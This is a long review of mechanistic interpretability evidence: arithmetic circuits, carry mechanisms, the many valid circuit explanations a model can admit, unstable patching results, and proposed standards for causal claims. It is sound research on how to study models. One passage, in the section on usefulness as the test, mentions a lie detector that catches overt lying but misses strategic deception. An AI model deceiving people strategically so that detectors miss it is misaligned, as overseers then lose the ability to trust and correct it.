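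The neurons' positions suggest a way to combine the two accounts. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B combines the two numbers in layer 18, while Nikankin and colleagues' neurons are spread over the second half of a very similar model. A neuron in layer 24 that responds to results between 150 and 180 may well be responding to a sum that earlier layers computed. If so, many of the rule neurons help turn the sum into an answer, and a much smaller group does the adding. This would help explain why Nikankin and colleagues needed 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, while Feucht and colleagues found 28 in one layer. But the studies used different ranges of numbers and different criteria for choosing neurons, so the comparison is only suggestive.

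The disagreement is partly substantive. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as one part of a larger mechanism, and the helix's weaker performance on multiplication and division supports this view. For addition, the Fourier account makes more specific predictions, including how the answer should change when researchers change an angle, whereas a list of rules gives no particular reason to expect directions learned from sums to control answers about months. A direct test would replace the same neurons' activity first with the best-fitting waves and then with the best-fitting rules, and compare how many questions the model still gets right.

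### Symbols, code and word problems

Models often solve a calculation in one format and fail on it in another. According to Naganna and colleagues, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 75% of their multiplication questions when they were written in symbols, 97% when they were written as Python code and 65% when they were written as word problems. They asked whether the model uses different neurons for each format or uses the same neurons less successfully in some formats.

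The most important neurons for the three formats overlapped most when the team kept the top 50–100 per layer. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons alone preserved nearly all of the later MLPs' contribution, and removing them did far more damage than removing random neurons. The team then copied the shared neurons' activity from calculations the model got right in one format to the same calculations it got wrong in another. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication, while copying random neurons' activity corrected almost none.

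Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from different circuits. The overlap and the ablations support a shared circuit, but the copying experiment is weaker evidence about the cause of the failures. The copied activity came from a run in which the model had already found the answer, so copying it could repair the output even if the original mistake happened earlier, for example when attention heads collected the numbers. ROME's edits to facts have the same limitation.

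The neurons' roles also varied more across formats than the set of neurons did. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons matched the same kinds of rule in all three, although the overlap between their labels was well above chance.

### Carrying

The studies above used numbers that fit in a single token. With longer numbers, a model usually has to write the answer from left to right, so it must anticipate carries from columns it has not reached. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that models predict these carries by looking only one digit ahead.

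Predicting a carry from only the next column to the right usually works for two numbers. In 147 + 255, however, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on whether the units produce a carry. They do, and the answer is 402, but a model that looks no further than the tens cannot determine that. With any other total, the tens digits would have been enough. With three numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 2, so totals of 8, 9, 18 and 19 are all ambiguous. Consistent with this, Baeumel and colleagues found that the heuristic works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more.

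Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down. If r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the one after that, and so on, the quantity is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. A small error in estimating Φ would not change the carry here, but if Φ were 0.99, the same error could push it past 1 and wrongly add a carry.

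Wen and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. In a two-dimensional map of its final layer, the states formed a cluster for each digit, and within each cluster they were arranged by the size of the carry. Wrong answers lay mostly between clusters and tended to be off by one. Φ also changed smoothly along the paths from one cluster to the next. This pattern fits a noisy estimate well, but a map of the final layer doesn't show how the model reached those states.

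*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) instead divides addition into the steps people learn at school: add two digits, make a carry, and use the carry. During training on five-digit sums, the model learned each digit of the answer separately. This is consistent with the school steps, but it does not show that the model represents a carry as a yes-or-no value.

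### A small model that learns to carry

A transformer can learn an explicit carry under the right conditions. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained models with 4.8 million parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. With spaces between digits, three runs answered 89%, 80% and 78% of questions correctly. The only run without spaces answered 1% correctly. This is probably because each space gives the model a position to prepare the next digit without also having to represent the previous one.

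In long multiplication, the carry can be much larger than 1. If S is the sum of the products in a column and γ is the carry coming in, then

digit = (S + γ) mod 10, and next carry = (S + γ)/10, rounded down

Satariyan and colleagues found that the state at the space before a digit lay on a ring, with the angle corresponding to γ. To test whether the model used this state, they copied it between questions that had different carries but nearly always the same S. With S = 27, for example, a carry of 10 gives the digit 7 and a carry of 5 gives 2. Copying in the state for a carry of 5 should therefore change the answer from 7 to 2.

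When the researchers patched the state after the fifth of the model's six layers, the digit in one of the middle columns changed as predicted in up to 84% of cases. Other middle columns gave weaker results because the model first assembled their carry at a neighbouring position. The test also leaves some doubt about what the ring represents, because S was the same in both questions and the copied state could have contained S + γ instead of γ alone.

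This is not evidence that language models carry in the same way, because the researchers trained their model only on multiplication and deliberately included many questions with several carries. They see their result as compatible with the bag of heuristics, since the large models' ordinary pretraining never included a format with a separate position for the carry. The experiment shows that where researchers find no explicit carry, the transformer architecture is not what prevents it.

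### How frontier models failed on long sums in 2025

Researchers cannot inspect the neurons of most commercial models, but they can study the models' mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, most released in 2025, to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell substantially as the numbers got longer, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. These results do not cover the current generation of models.

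Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a few digits. In a close-carry error, it carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Most of Claude's mistakes were close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the numbers.

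Digit misalignment seems to depend partly on tokenization. GPT-5's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, with any remainder in a shorter group at the end, and the model was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Studies of single-token numbers could not have found this problem, because the model has no digits to line up when each number is one token.

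The close-carry errors looked largely random and independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it should correctly answer a sum containing n close carries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.02, a model would get each close carry right 98% of the time, but it would correctly answer only about 74% of sums containing 15 of them. The formula matched the errors well for some models, especially Gemma 3 27B, but several others made fewer mistakes than predicted near the end of the answer.

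Errors like these would fit Wen and colleagues' proposal that models estimate carries imprecisely, but they would also fit a one-digit lookahead. Bie and colleagues' column totals include any carry from the right, so a total of 10 can come from two digits that add up to 10, which a one-digit lookahead can resolve, or from two digits that add up to 9, plus a carry, which it cannot. If models also fail often when the digits themselves add up to 10, the lookahead account is at best incomplete.

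## Whether an analysis yields one explanation or many

Two researchers can describe the same arithmetic neuron differently, one as a rule and the other as a wave, and both descriptions may pass their tests. In a model with billions of weights, nobody can check how many other descriptions would pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues therefore trained networks small enough for a computer to list and test huge numbers of candidate explanations.

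One study treated an explanation as an algorithm together with the place in the network that carries it out. Two explanations of the same behaviour conflict if they give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Their main example computes XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched it in the two ways that interpretability researchers usually work:

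- **Circuit first.** They ran every subset of the network on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of the neurons in each subset.
- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down an algorithm for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate value with the one from another input, in both the algorithm and the network. A perfect match gave the same output in both for every pair of inputs.

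The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 valid readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. The second search tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

A network built by hand shows how one function can have two valid circuits. It has four hidden neurons, which output zero whenever the formula gives a negative number:

h₁ = A − B, h₂ = B − A, h₃ = A + B, h₄ = A + B − 1

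The network's output is h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

| A | B | First circuit: h₁ + h₂ | Second circuit: h₃ − 2h₄ | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first circuit checks for "A without B, or B without A", and the second for "at least one, but not both". Either circuit is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary, and the correct explanation must include both. Ablating them separately and then together would show this.

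Ablation cannot resolve the other kind of ambiguity, in which one circuit has several readings. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues listed 24 valid readings of a single circuit. One of its neurons was most active when both inputs were 0, less active when one was 1, and least active when both were 1. This neuron computes "not both" if activations above −0.003 count as 1, and "neither" if the cut-off is 0.321. A second neuron could also be read in both ways, so the two could swap roles.

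As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the other search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so the algorithm-first test compares just 16 pairs, and a candidate could pass by luck. More importantly, two different algorithms both passed perfectly in the same network, and this result does not depend on the counting method.

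### Circuits as statistical estimates

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model. They usually score each connection on each prompt by how much patching the connection changes the output, then average the scores over a set of prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample, which could have come out differently with other prompts.

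In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of these scores across prompts was about half the mean. Calculating the scores exactly is slow, so many searches use a faster approximation called edge attribution patching. With this method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

To see how this affects the circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from the original prompts and repeated the search on each. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.56. Two circuits with 100 connections each would have that overlap if they shared 72.

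The settings of the search could matter even more. One task was to continue a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, two versions of the search produced circuits for this task with an overlap of only 0.086, although both matched the full model's answers on about 80% of prompts. The circuits for the other two tasks also changed with the settings, but they disagreed with this model on roughly 70–80% of prompts, so they provide little evidence about whether good explanations would change too.

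An unstable search is different from a behaviour with several valid explanations. Averaging over more prompts would make the scores more reliable, but it would not help a researcher choose between the two XOR circuits, because both are perfect. Méloux and colleagues point out that instability is consistent with several valid circuits but does not prove that they exist.

### Varying the analyst's choices

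Two careful analysts might use different settings and report different conclusions about the same model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this would happen for the task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with "Mary" or "John". The study varied seven choices, using only options from published software:

1. the formula for scoring connections
2. the method of ablation
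3. the way of corrupting the prompts
4. the measure of performance
5. the threshold that determines the circuit's size
6. the wording of the prompts
7. the random seed that selects the prompts

These choices gave 15,840 combinations, but only 7,561 produced a circuit that met the performance threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

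The flip rate is the probability that two combinations lead to different statements. If n analyses out of N give a particular statement, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where the sum runs over all the statements. If six analyses out of ten point to early layers and four to late ones, the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 53%. For GPT-2 small it was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41% of the circuits, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28%. Using the same performance measure throughout reduced the flip rate only to 59.4%.

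Mahale regards the two most common statements as contradictory, but they mostly describe circuits of very different sizes. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000, which is nearly a third of all the connections in the model. A tiny circuit may well include only the last steps of a computation, while a huge one also includes the early steps, so both statements could be true. Comparing only circuits of the same size gives a fairer picture:

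| Comparison | Flip rate, circuits found | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same size, statement about layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

The last row is the best evidence that the conclusion depends on the analyst. Even when two circuits have the same number of connections, the analyses disagree more than a quarter of the time about which part of the model contributes most. They still agree more often than random circuits would, so the searches do find something about the model. The study covers only one model and one task, and more than half of the planned analyses had to be discarded.

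### Do the different circuits do the same thing?

Different circuits would matter less if they were interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues give the strongest evidence that they may be. They gave five Pythia models sequences in which a group of five words appeared twice, and each model had to predict the word that had followed the group the first time. They varied how common the words were, repeated each search for a circuit three times, and obtained 75 circuits.

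In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the circuits found by repeated searches with the same kind of words had an average overlap of only 0.39. Yet a circuit from one search worked about as well on the prompts from another. Connections found only in the circuits for one group of words improved accuracy on the other groups by 81–97% as much as on that group. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that was missing when only the connections common to all five were used.

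These shared connections included most of the links from previous-token heads to induction heads, so the familiar explanation of copying was much more consistent across circuits than any exact list of connections. The circuits were not fully interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer words.

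Mahale's circuits do not look interchangeable either. Any two of them agreed on 60.3% of examples about whether the answer was right, but circuits that are right equally often will agree on many examples by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For these circuits it was 0.015, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59.7% agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits cannot be different versions of one mechanism.

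The low kappa shows that the circuits behave differently, but they could still share a mechanism. The smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, so many of their answers may have been close to guesses. The largest were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on a few mistakes, which ablating everything outside the circuit could have caused.

Chance agreement also weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' results. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed about whether the answer was right on 78–93% of examples. But those circuits averaged 88–96% accuracy, so we would expect them to agree on about 79–92% of examples by chance. Their better evidence is that connections found with one group of words also help with the others.

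The two studies may disagree partly because they searched for circuits differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used a slower method that tests connections by patching them one at a time. They also tried a fast approximation similar to those in Mahale's study. In the four larger models, its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for circuits of the same size found by the slower method. Some of Mahale's circuits may therefore differ because the search did poorly rather than because GPT-2 small has many ways to choose a name.

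### Patching a route the model does not use

Patching can also make an unused part of a model look like the mechanism behind a behavior. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied patches that change a component's activity along only one direction instead of replacing all of it. Researchers use such patches because a model may represent a property as a combination of many neurons.

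Their simplest example is a network that copies its input using three hidden units. Unit 1 receives the input but is not connected to the output. Unit 2 is connected to the output but is always zero. Unit 3 receives the input and passes it on. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the sum of units 1 and 2 from a run on 5. The sum has to rise from 1 to 5, and the patch divides the increase equally between the two units:

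| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output (2 × unit 2 + unit 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch produces exactly the output we would expect if units 1 and 2 carried the signal, but in normal use they contribute nothing. The patch activates unit 2 using information that unit 1 holds but cannot pass on.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. Patching along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference. A direction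 in the residual stream remained nearly as effective after they removed the corresponding part, so patching along a direction can also find information that the model uses.

Edits to facts can also work through routes the model does not normally use. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits with a change along one direction, and the effect almost vanished when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. This could explain why edits succeed in layers where tracing does not locate the fact. The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found could also explain it.

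In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. They point out that unit 3, which everyone agrees carries the signal, fails the same test. Patching it from 1 to 5 changes the output to 5, but removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves an output of only 1.8. They also note that the patch in GPT-2 small's MLP changed the model's answer just 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In their view, several descriptions of the small network's computation are valid.

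The first objection shows that the test can reject a real mechanism, so a direction that fails it is not necessarily illusory. But Makelov and colleagues have evidence that does not depend on this test. Patching the whole layer did not have the expected effect, and they found equally misleading directions after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Since such directions appear even in a random layer, finding one is weak evidence about what the model learned. They concede that in the small network, a different choice of coordinates would make the misleading direction look like the real one. Their argument therefore depends on treating components such as MLP layers as meaningful units.

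### What the replies need to be true

One reply to all these results is that the competing explanations are equivalent, just as physicists can describe the same motion with different equations. This would be true if each explanation could be translated into the other, or if both followed from a more complete one, as happened in the dispute over permutation networks. The neuron that can be read as computing either "not both" or "neither" is an example, because both readings follow from the fuller description that its activity falls as more inputs are 1. The two circuits in the hand-built XOR network are not equivalent in this way, because they use different neurons and a researcher could remove either one and leave the other working.

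Another reply is that researchers should choose the simplest explanation. That would require a measure of simplicity that singles out one explanation, and a reason to think that the network uses the simplest method available. In the hand-built network, both circuits have two hidden neurons and six connections, so they are equally simple by that count. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their experiments. Even if one circuit were clearly the simplest, it could be misleading, because it would leave out any second route that the network also uses.

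Tiny networks may also be a poor guide to language models, but this objection works only if something about larger models rules out most of the alternative explanations. Having many tasks to learn might do so, by leaving a model less spare capacity for each. When Méloux and colleagues trained their networks on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell until there were about four functions, then levelled off. But the number of explanations also rose with the size of the network. Language models are both larger and trained on far more tasks, so we cannot tell which effect would be stronger.

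Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This shows that there can still be many valid circuits when the data is more complex, but those layers were as small as the XOR network, so it doesn't show that the same is true of larger layers. The experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia use realistic models, but their searches are approximate and can't distinguish several valid circuits from noise as clearly as a full list of circuits can.

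A researcher might not need a unique explanation. If the aim is to predict or control a model's behaviour, any explanation that lets them do so reliably is good enough. But it has to keep working wherever people will use it, including in situations the researcher did not test.

None of these replies justifies claiming to have found "the" mechanism after one successful search. The claim is riskiest when it specifies an exact set of connections, since those change most between searches. A broader claim, such as that Pythia models copy repeated text using induction heads, has better support because the same heads keep appearing in circuits that otherwise differ.

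## Which standards of evidence would have predicted the revisions

In 2026, three groups of researchers proposed rules for what a paper should show before it claims to have found a mechanism. One way to test these rules is to ask whether a reader who applied them when each past claim came out would have predicted its revision.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

In February, Joshi and colleagues proposed ranking claims and evidence on the same three-step scale, which they took from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom step is association, meaning that two things vary together, as when a probe can read a sum from layer 16 of a model. The middle step is intervention, which shows what changes when researchers alter a component. The top step is for counterfactual claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt if a component had been different. Joshi and colleagues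 also put words such as "stores" and "the circuit" on the top step, because they suggest that a component is necessary or that nothing else performs its function. Under their rule, a claim should never rank higher than its evidence.

In a review of 186 claims from 50 papers, 53.5% were worded so that a reader could take them to mean more than the method had shown. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it.

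The percentage depends heavily on who judges the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main judgements under human supervision. When seven language models, including Opus 4.5, judged the claims from fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The team's own materials are also inconsistent about the common verb "encodes", which is on the top step in the instructions for judging but on the bottom step in the checklist for researchers.

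Knowing whether overstated claims fail more often than others would help predict revisions. Joshi and colleagues recorded which claims later work had replicated, but their analysis script has that comparison switched off. Their examples suggest that wording is a weak guide. Two of these examples, both unnamed papers, closely resemble the work on fact storage and on the Clock algorithm, and both claimed more than their evidence supported. Yet they note that several groups have independently replicated the findings about the algorithm.

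### Stating the assumptions

Economists who claim that one thing causes another are expected to state what must be true for their data to support the claim. In May, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, asked interpretability researchers to do the same. A paper would have to:

1. say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim
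2. name the method that supports the claim
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section
4. test each main assumption, or say what finding would count against it
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed

For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the components cover every route to the behaviour, patching does not activate a normally idle route, and the measure reflects the behaviour of interest. The list fits the past cases well. The choice of measure was a major weakness of the induction-head hypothesis, and Makelov and colleagues warned that patching can activate idle routes.

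Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section on assumptions. Eight relied wholly or partly on a score such as faithfulness without separately explaining why it would single out one mechanism. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the result can't be generalized to the field. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but this is weak evidence because the two coders read only abstracts and publication details, where a section of the main text would not appear.

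A paper can also show where its explanation is weak without listing its assumptions. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers in GPT-2 small and reported how badly their circuit could fail a completeness test, so Lin and Liu are wrong to complain that the team never addressed the possibility of parallel routes. A reader would learn more about the circuit's weak points from those experiments than from a numbered list of assumptions.

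### Auditing findings after publication

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) begin *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with the dispute over permutation networks because both conflicting papers had passed peer review. In June, they called for a public platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms and negative results too small for a paper. Users would gradually turn the common lessons into guidelines. The platform would also record which claims rest on which assumptions, so readers would get a warning if an assumption failed.

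The team has not yet tried the planned platform with users, and it might not have prevented the dispute that inspired it. The sample guidelines include using interventions and testing on more than hand-picked examples, but both teams in the dispute had already intervened on their networks and studied many of them. A new analysis of the weights, combined with a harder test, resolved the dispute. A platform could perhaps have prompted someone to attempt this sooner.

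Mahale answers the call for auditing with a number. European law requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, and Mahale proposes accepting a conclusion as evidence only if enough of the reasonable ways to do the analysis lead to it. If α is the share of disagreement that a regulator will tolerate, the condition is

share of analyses that give the most common conclusion ≥ 1 − α

At α = 0.2, the study's most lenient value, the share has to reach 80%. For GPT-2 small it was 41.1%, and even the coarsest version of the conclusion, which had only two possible forms, reached 72.9%.

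Checking whether different analysts find the same circuit would be useful, but they can agree and still be wrong about what their result means. Several teams averaged causal tracing over many facts and found the same early-to-middle MLP layers, but the tracing results did not predict where an edit would work.

### Usefulness as the test

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks where success would indicate progress towards a real goal in AI safety.

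The team draws this lesson partly from its work on sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal state as a small number of active features. For much of 2024, it tried to make these features reproduce the original state more accurately. The scores improved, but the team could not tell what the remaining error meant. It learned more from testing the prediction, which proved mostly false, that classifiers built on the features would work better on unfamiliar data.

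Joshi and colleagues object that success on a task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. The DeepMind team acknowledges in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a lie detector could do perfectly on a test by catching models that openly write "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. Lan and colleagues add that researchers must decide what good steering is and which situations to test before they can say that a method "works" in steering a model.

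ROME was a useful editing tool, but Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. A test of usefulness would have exposed this problem if researchers had applied it to the explanation as well as the tool.

The DeepMind team would probably accept that experiment as a proxy task, because they allow any falsifiable prediction to serve as one when the research aims at understanding. The pragmatic view therefore conflicts less with the other proposals than it first appears to. The larger disagreement is about what to study. The team wants a more convincing justification for work on toy models and GPT-2 small, since the findings may not carry over to frontier models.

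### The case for publishing indirect evidence

Stricter standards could also delay useful work. Olsson and colleagues expected indirect evidence to become common as interpretability advanced, and compared their approach to neuroscience, where researchers learn from injuries and from how the brain develops. They wanted to establish a norm of reporting such evidence "even when it is not fully conclusive".

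Later events mostly support them. Their paper gave other researchers a specific hypothesis, a way to measure it and a list of its possible flaws. Stating assumptions helps others find a claim's weak point, but it doesn't make the claim correct. The paper did much of what Lin and Liu now ask for, and later work still had to revise its central hypothesis.

The drawback is that some later papers repeated the induction heads hypothesis without its hedges. Joshi and colleagues deliberately judged hedged claims as if they were unhedged, to measure what someone skimming an abstract might take away. That is hard on careful authors, but it describes fairly well how those later papers treated the hypothesis.

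### Scoring five claims

Seven standards cover most of what went wrong in the earlier cases:

- **Measure:** the measure matches the ability that the claim names.
- **Rivals:** researchers test rival mechanisms together and control for any overlap between them.
- **Retraining:** if the claim is about how an ability develops, researchers test it by changing the training.
- **Items:** predictions hold for individual questions, facts or tokens as well as on average.
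- **Routes:** researchers look for other parts of the model that could also do the job.
- **Repeats:** the result holds across random seeds, architectures and model sizes.
- **Scope:** the claim goes no further than the evidence.

The table applies the standards to the strongest version of each claim: that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models, that transformers learn in context by gradient descent, that middle MLP layers store facts and tracing finds them, that networks learn modular addition by using the Clock, and that networks combine permutations by multiplying representation matrices. "Clue" means that the shortfall pointed to the later revision.

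| Claim | Measure | Rivals | Retraining | Items | Routes | Repeats | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Partly met, clue | Not met, clue | Partly met, clue | Partly met, clue | Not met, clue | Partly met, no clue | Met |
| Gradient descent | Not met, clue | Partly met, clue | Not relevant | Met | Not met, unclear | Partly met, clue | Partly met, clue |
| Fact storage | Partly met, clue | Partly met, clue | Not relevant | Not met, clue | Not met, clue | Partly met, no clue | Partly met, clue |
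| Clock | Met | Not met, no clue | Not relevant | Met | Met | Partly met, clue | Partly met, clue |
| Group representations | Met | Not met, clue | Not relevant | Met | Met | Met | Partly met, clue |

Olsson and colleagues partly met the standard on measures because they clearly stated theirs, a difference in token loss, but most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot accuracy. They asked why, if the mechanism changed in larger models, there was "no visible sign of the change in all our measurements". The token-loss difference probably could not detect it. They did well on scope because they graded their evidence separately for small and large models.

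The title of von Oswald and colleagues' paper, "Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent," refers to in-context learning in general, but the evidence came from regression problems. The team mainly compared its networks with versions of gradient descent, while a wider comparison by Akyürek and colleagues found algorithms that matched deeper networks better. The match with gradient descent was also looser for networks with ordinary attention, another early sign that the claim would need narrowing.

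Fact storage has the clearest failure on individual items, because Meng and colleagues compared only the averages for tracing and editing.

The Clock explanation was not compared with a rival at first, but that omission would not have predicted its revision, because the Clock would have fit the original network's logits better than the Pizza. The revision began when Zhong and colleagues changed the attention and found networks that behaved differently.

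The account of permutation networks met more of the standards than any other claim in the table. Chughtai and colleagues tested it on seven groups, two architectures and several seeds. But the coset explanation predicts nearly the same logits, so repeating the comparison on more networks could not have shown which explanation was right.

### Claims that held up

Anyone who fills in this table knows how each claim turned out, and "partly met" is vague enough to let them judge a failed claim too harshly. Even coders without that knowledge have trouble agreeing. Lin and Liu's two coders had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26 on whether papers disclosed their assumptions.

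There is also a selection problem. These five claims are in the table because later work revised them, and a standard that every paper fails cannot predict which claims will need revision. A fairer test includes some claims that survived. Three narrower ones come from the same research:

- Induction heads copy repeated text. Şahin and colleagues supported this when they reduced the reward for copying and both the heads and the copying became weaker. Olsson and colleagues had not compared rival ways of copying or looked for other routes, and they had trained each model only once. Part of the claim is true by definition, since they identified the heads by their copying. That models depend on these heads to copy is a real finding.
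- Networks with standard attention can produce the Clock's logits. Later studies found this in other networks, although the first hidden layer may work more like the Pizza. Nanda and colleagues had no rival algorithm to test, and their detailed evidence came mainly from one network.
- ROME can change a model's answer to a statement and its paraphrases while leaving most similar subjects alone. Meng and colleagues compared it with other editing methods, but their main figures came from one model. They also acknowledged that the edits work in only one direction.

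The next table shows how many claims fell short of each standard when they came out, counting "partly met" as falling short. Each count excludes claims to which the standard does not apply.

| Standard | Revised claims that fell short | Surviving claims that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Rivals | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Retraining | 1 of 1 | None to compare |
| Items | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
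| Routes | 3 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Repeats | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Scope | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 |

Repeating a result across models is good practice, but it would not have predicted which claims were revised. None of the three claims that survived fully met this standard, and the one claim that did was later revised. Testing rival explanations would have cast doubt on every revised claim, but also on two of the three that survived.

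Scope seems to best separate the claims that survived from those that were revised, but this is largely a result of how the comparison is made. The surviving claims are narrow because later research showed how much the evidence supported. Someone reading the original papers would have had to guess those limits.

That leaves two standards, the choice of measure and predictions for individual items. Every claim that fell short on either one needed revision, but eight claims are too few to prove much. If each of the six standards with a comparison were met or missed at random, with even odds for each claim, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one of them sorted the eight claims with no more than two mistakes, as the choice of measure does.

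Later experiments are a better reason to trust these two standards, because directly applying each one changed the conclusion. In larger models, Yin and Steinhardt's ranking of induction heads and function-vector heads reversed when they changed only the measure. Hase and colleagues found that the apparent link between tracing and editing disappeared when they compared the two fact by fact.

The Clock explanation and the explanation of the permutation networks met both standards, so neither standard would have predicted their revision. For small networks like these, it would have been more useful to vary the architecture and to ask what other mechanism would produce the same outputs.

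### What researchers could have afforded

Some of these tests were impossible when the claims came out. In 2022, nobody could have controlled for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, because researchers didn't describe function vectors until 2023. The Pizza algorithm and the coset explanation also came after the claims they challenged.

Olsson and colleagues could have measured few-shot accuracy, as the GPT-3 paper did in 2020, but they would have learned little about their smallest models, which were the easiest to ablate and would probably have failed most few-shot tasks. A useful test needed ablations in larger models, which the team left out because of the compute required.

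Retraining was expensive for most university groups but probably not for Anthropic. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. In the HAPAX run, Şahin and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on 41.7 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters, and they put the jump at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training, which implies about 250 billion tokens in total. The HAPAX run would therefore have cost roughly one-eightieth as much as that model.

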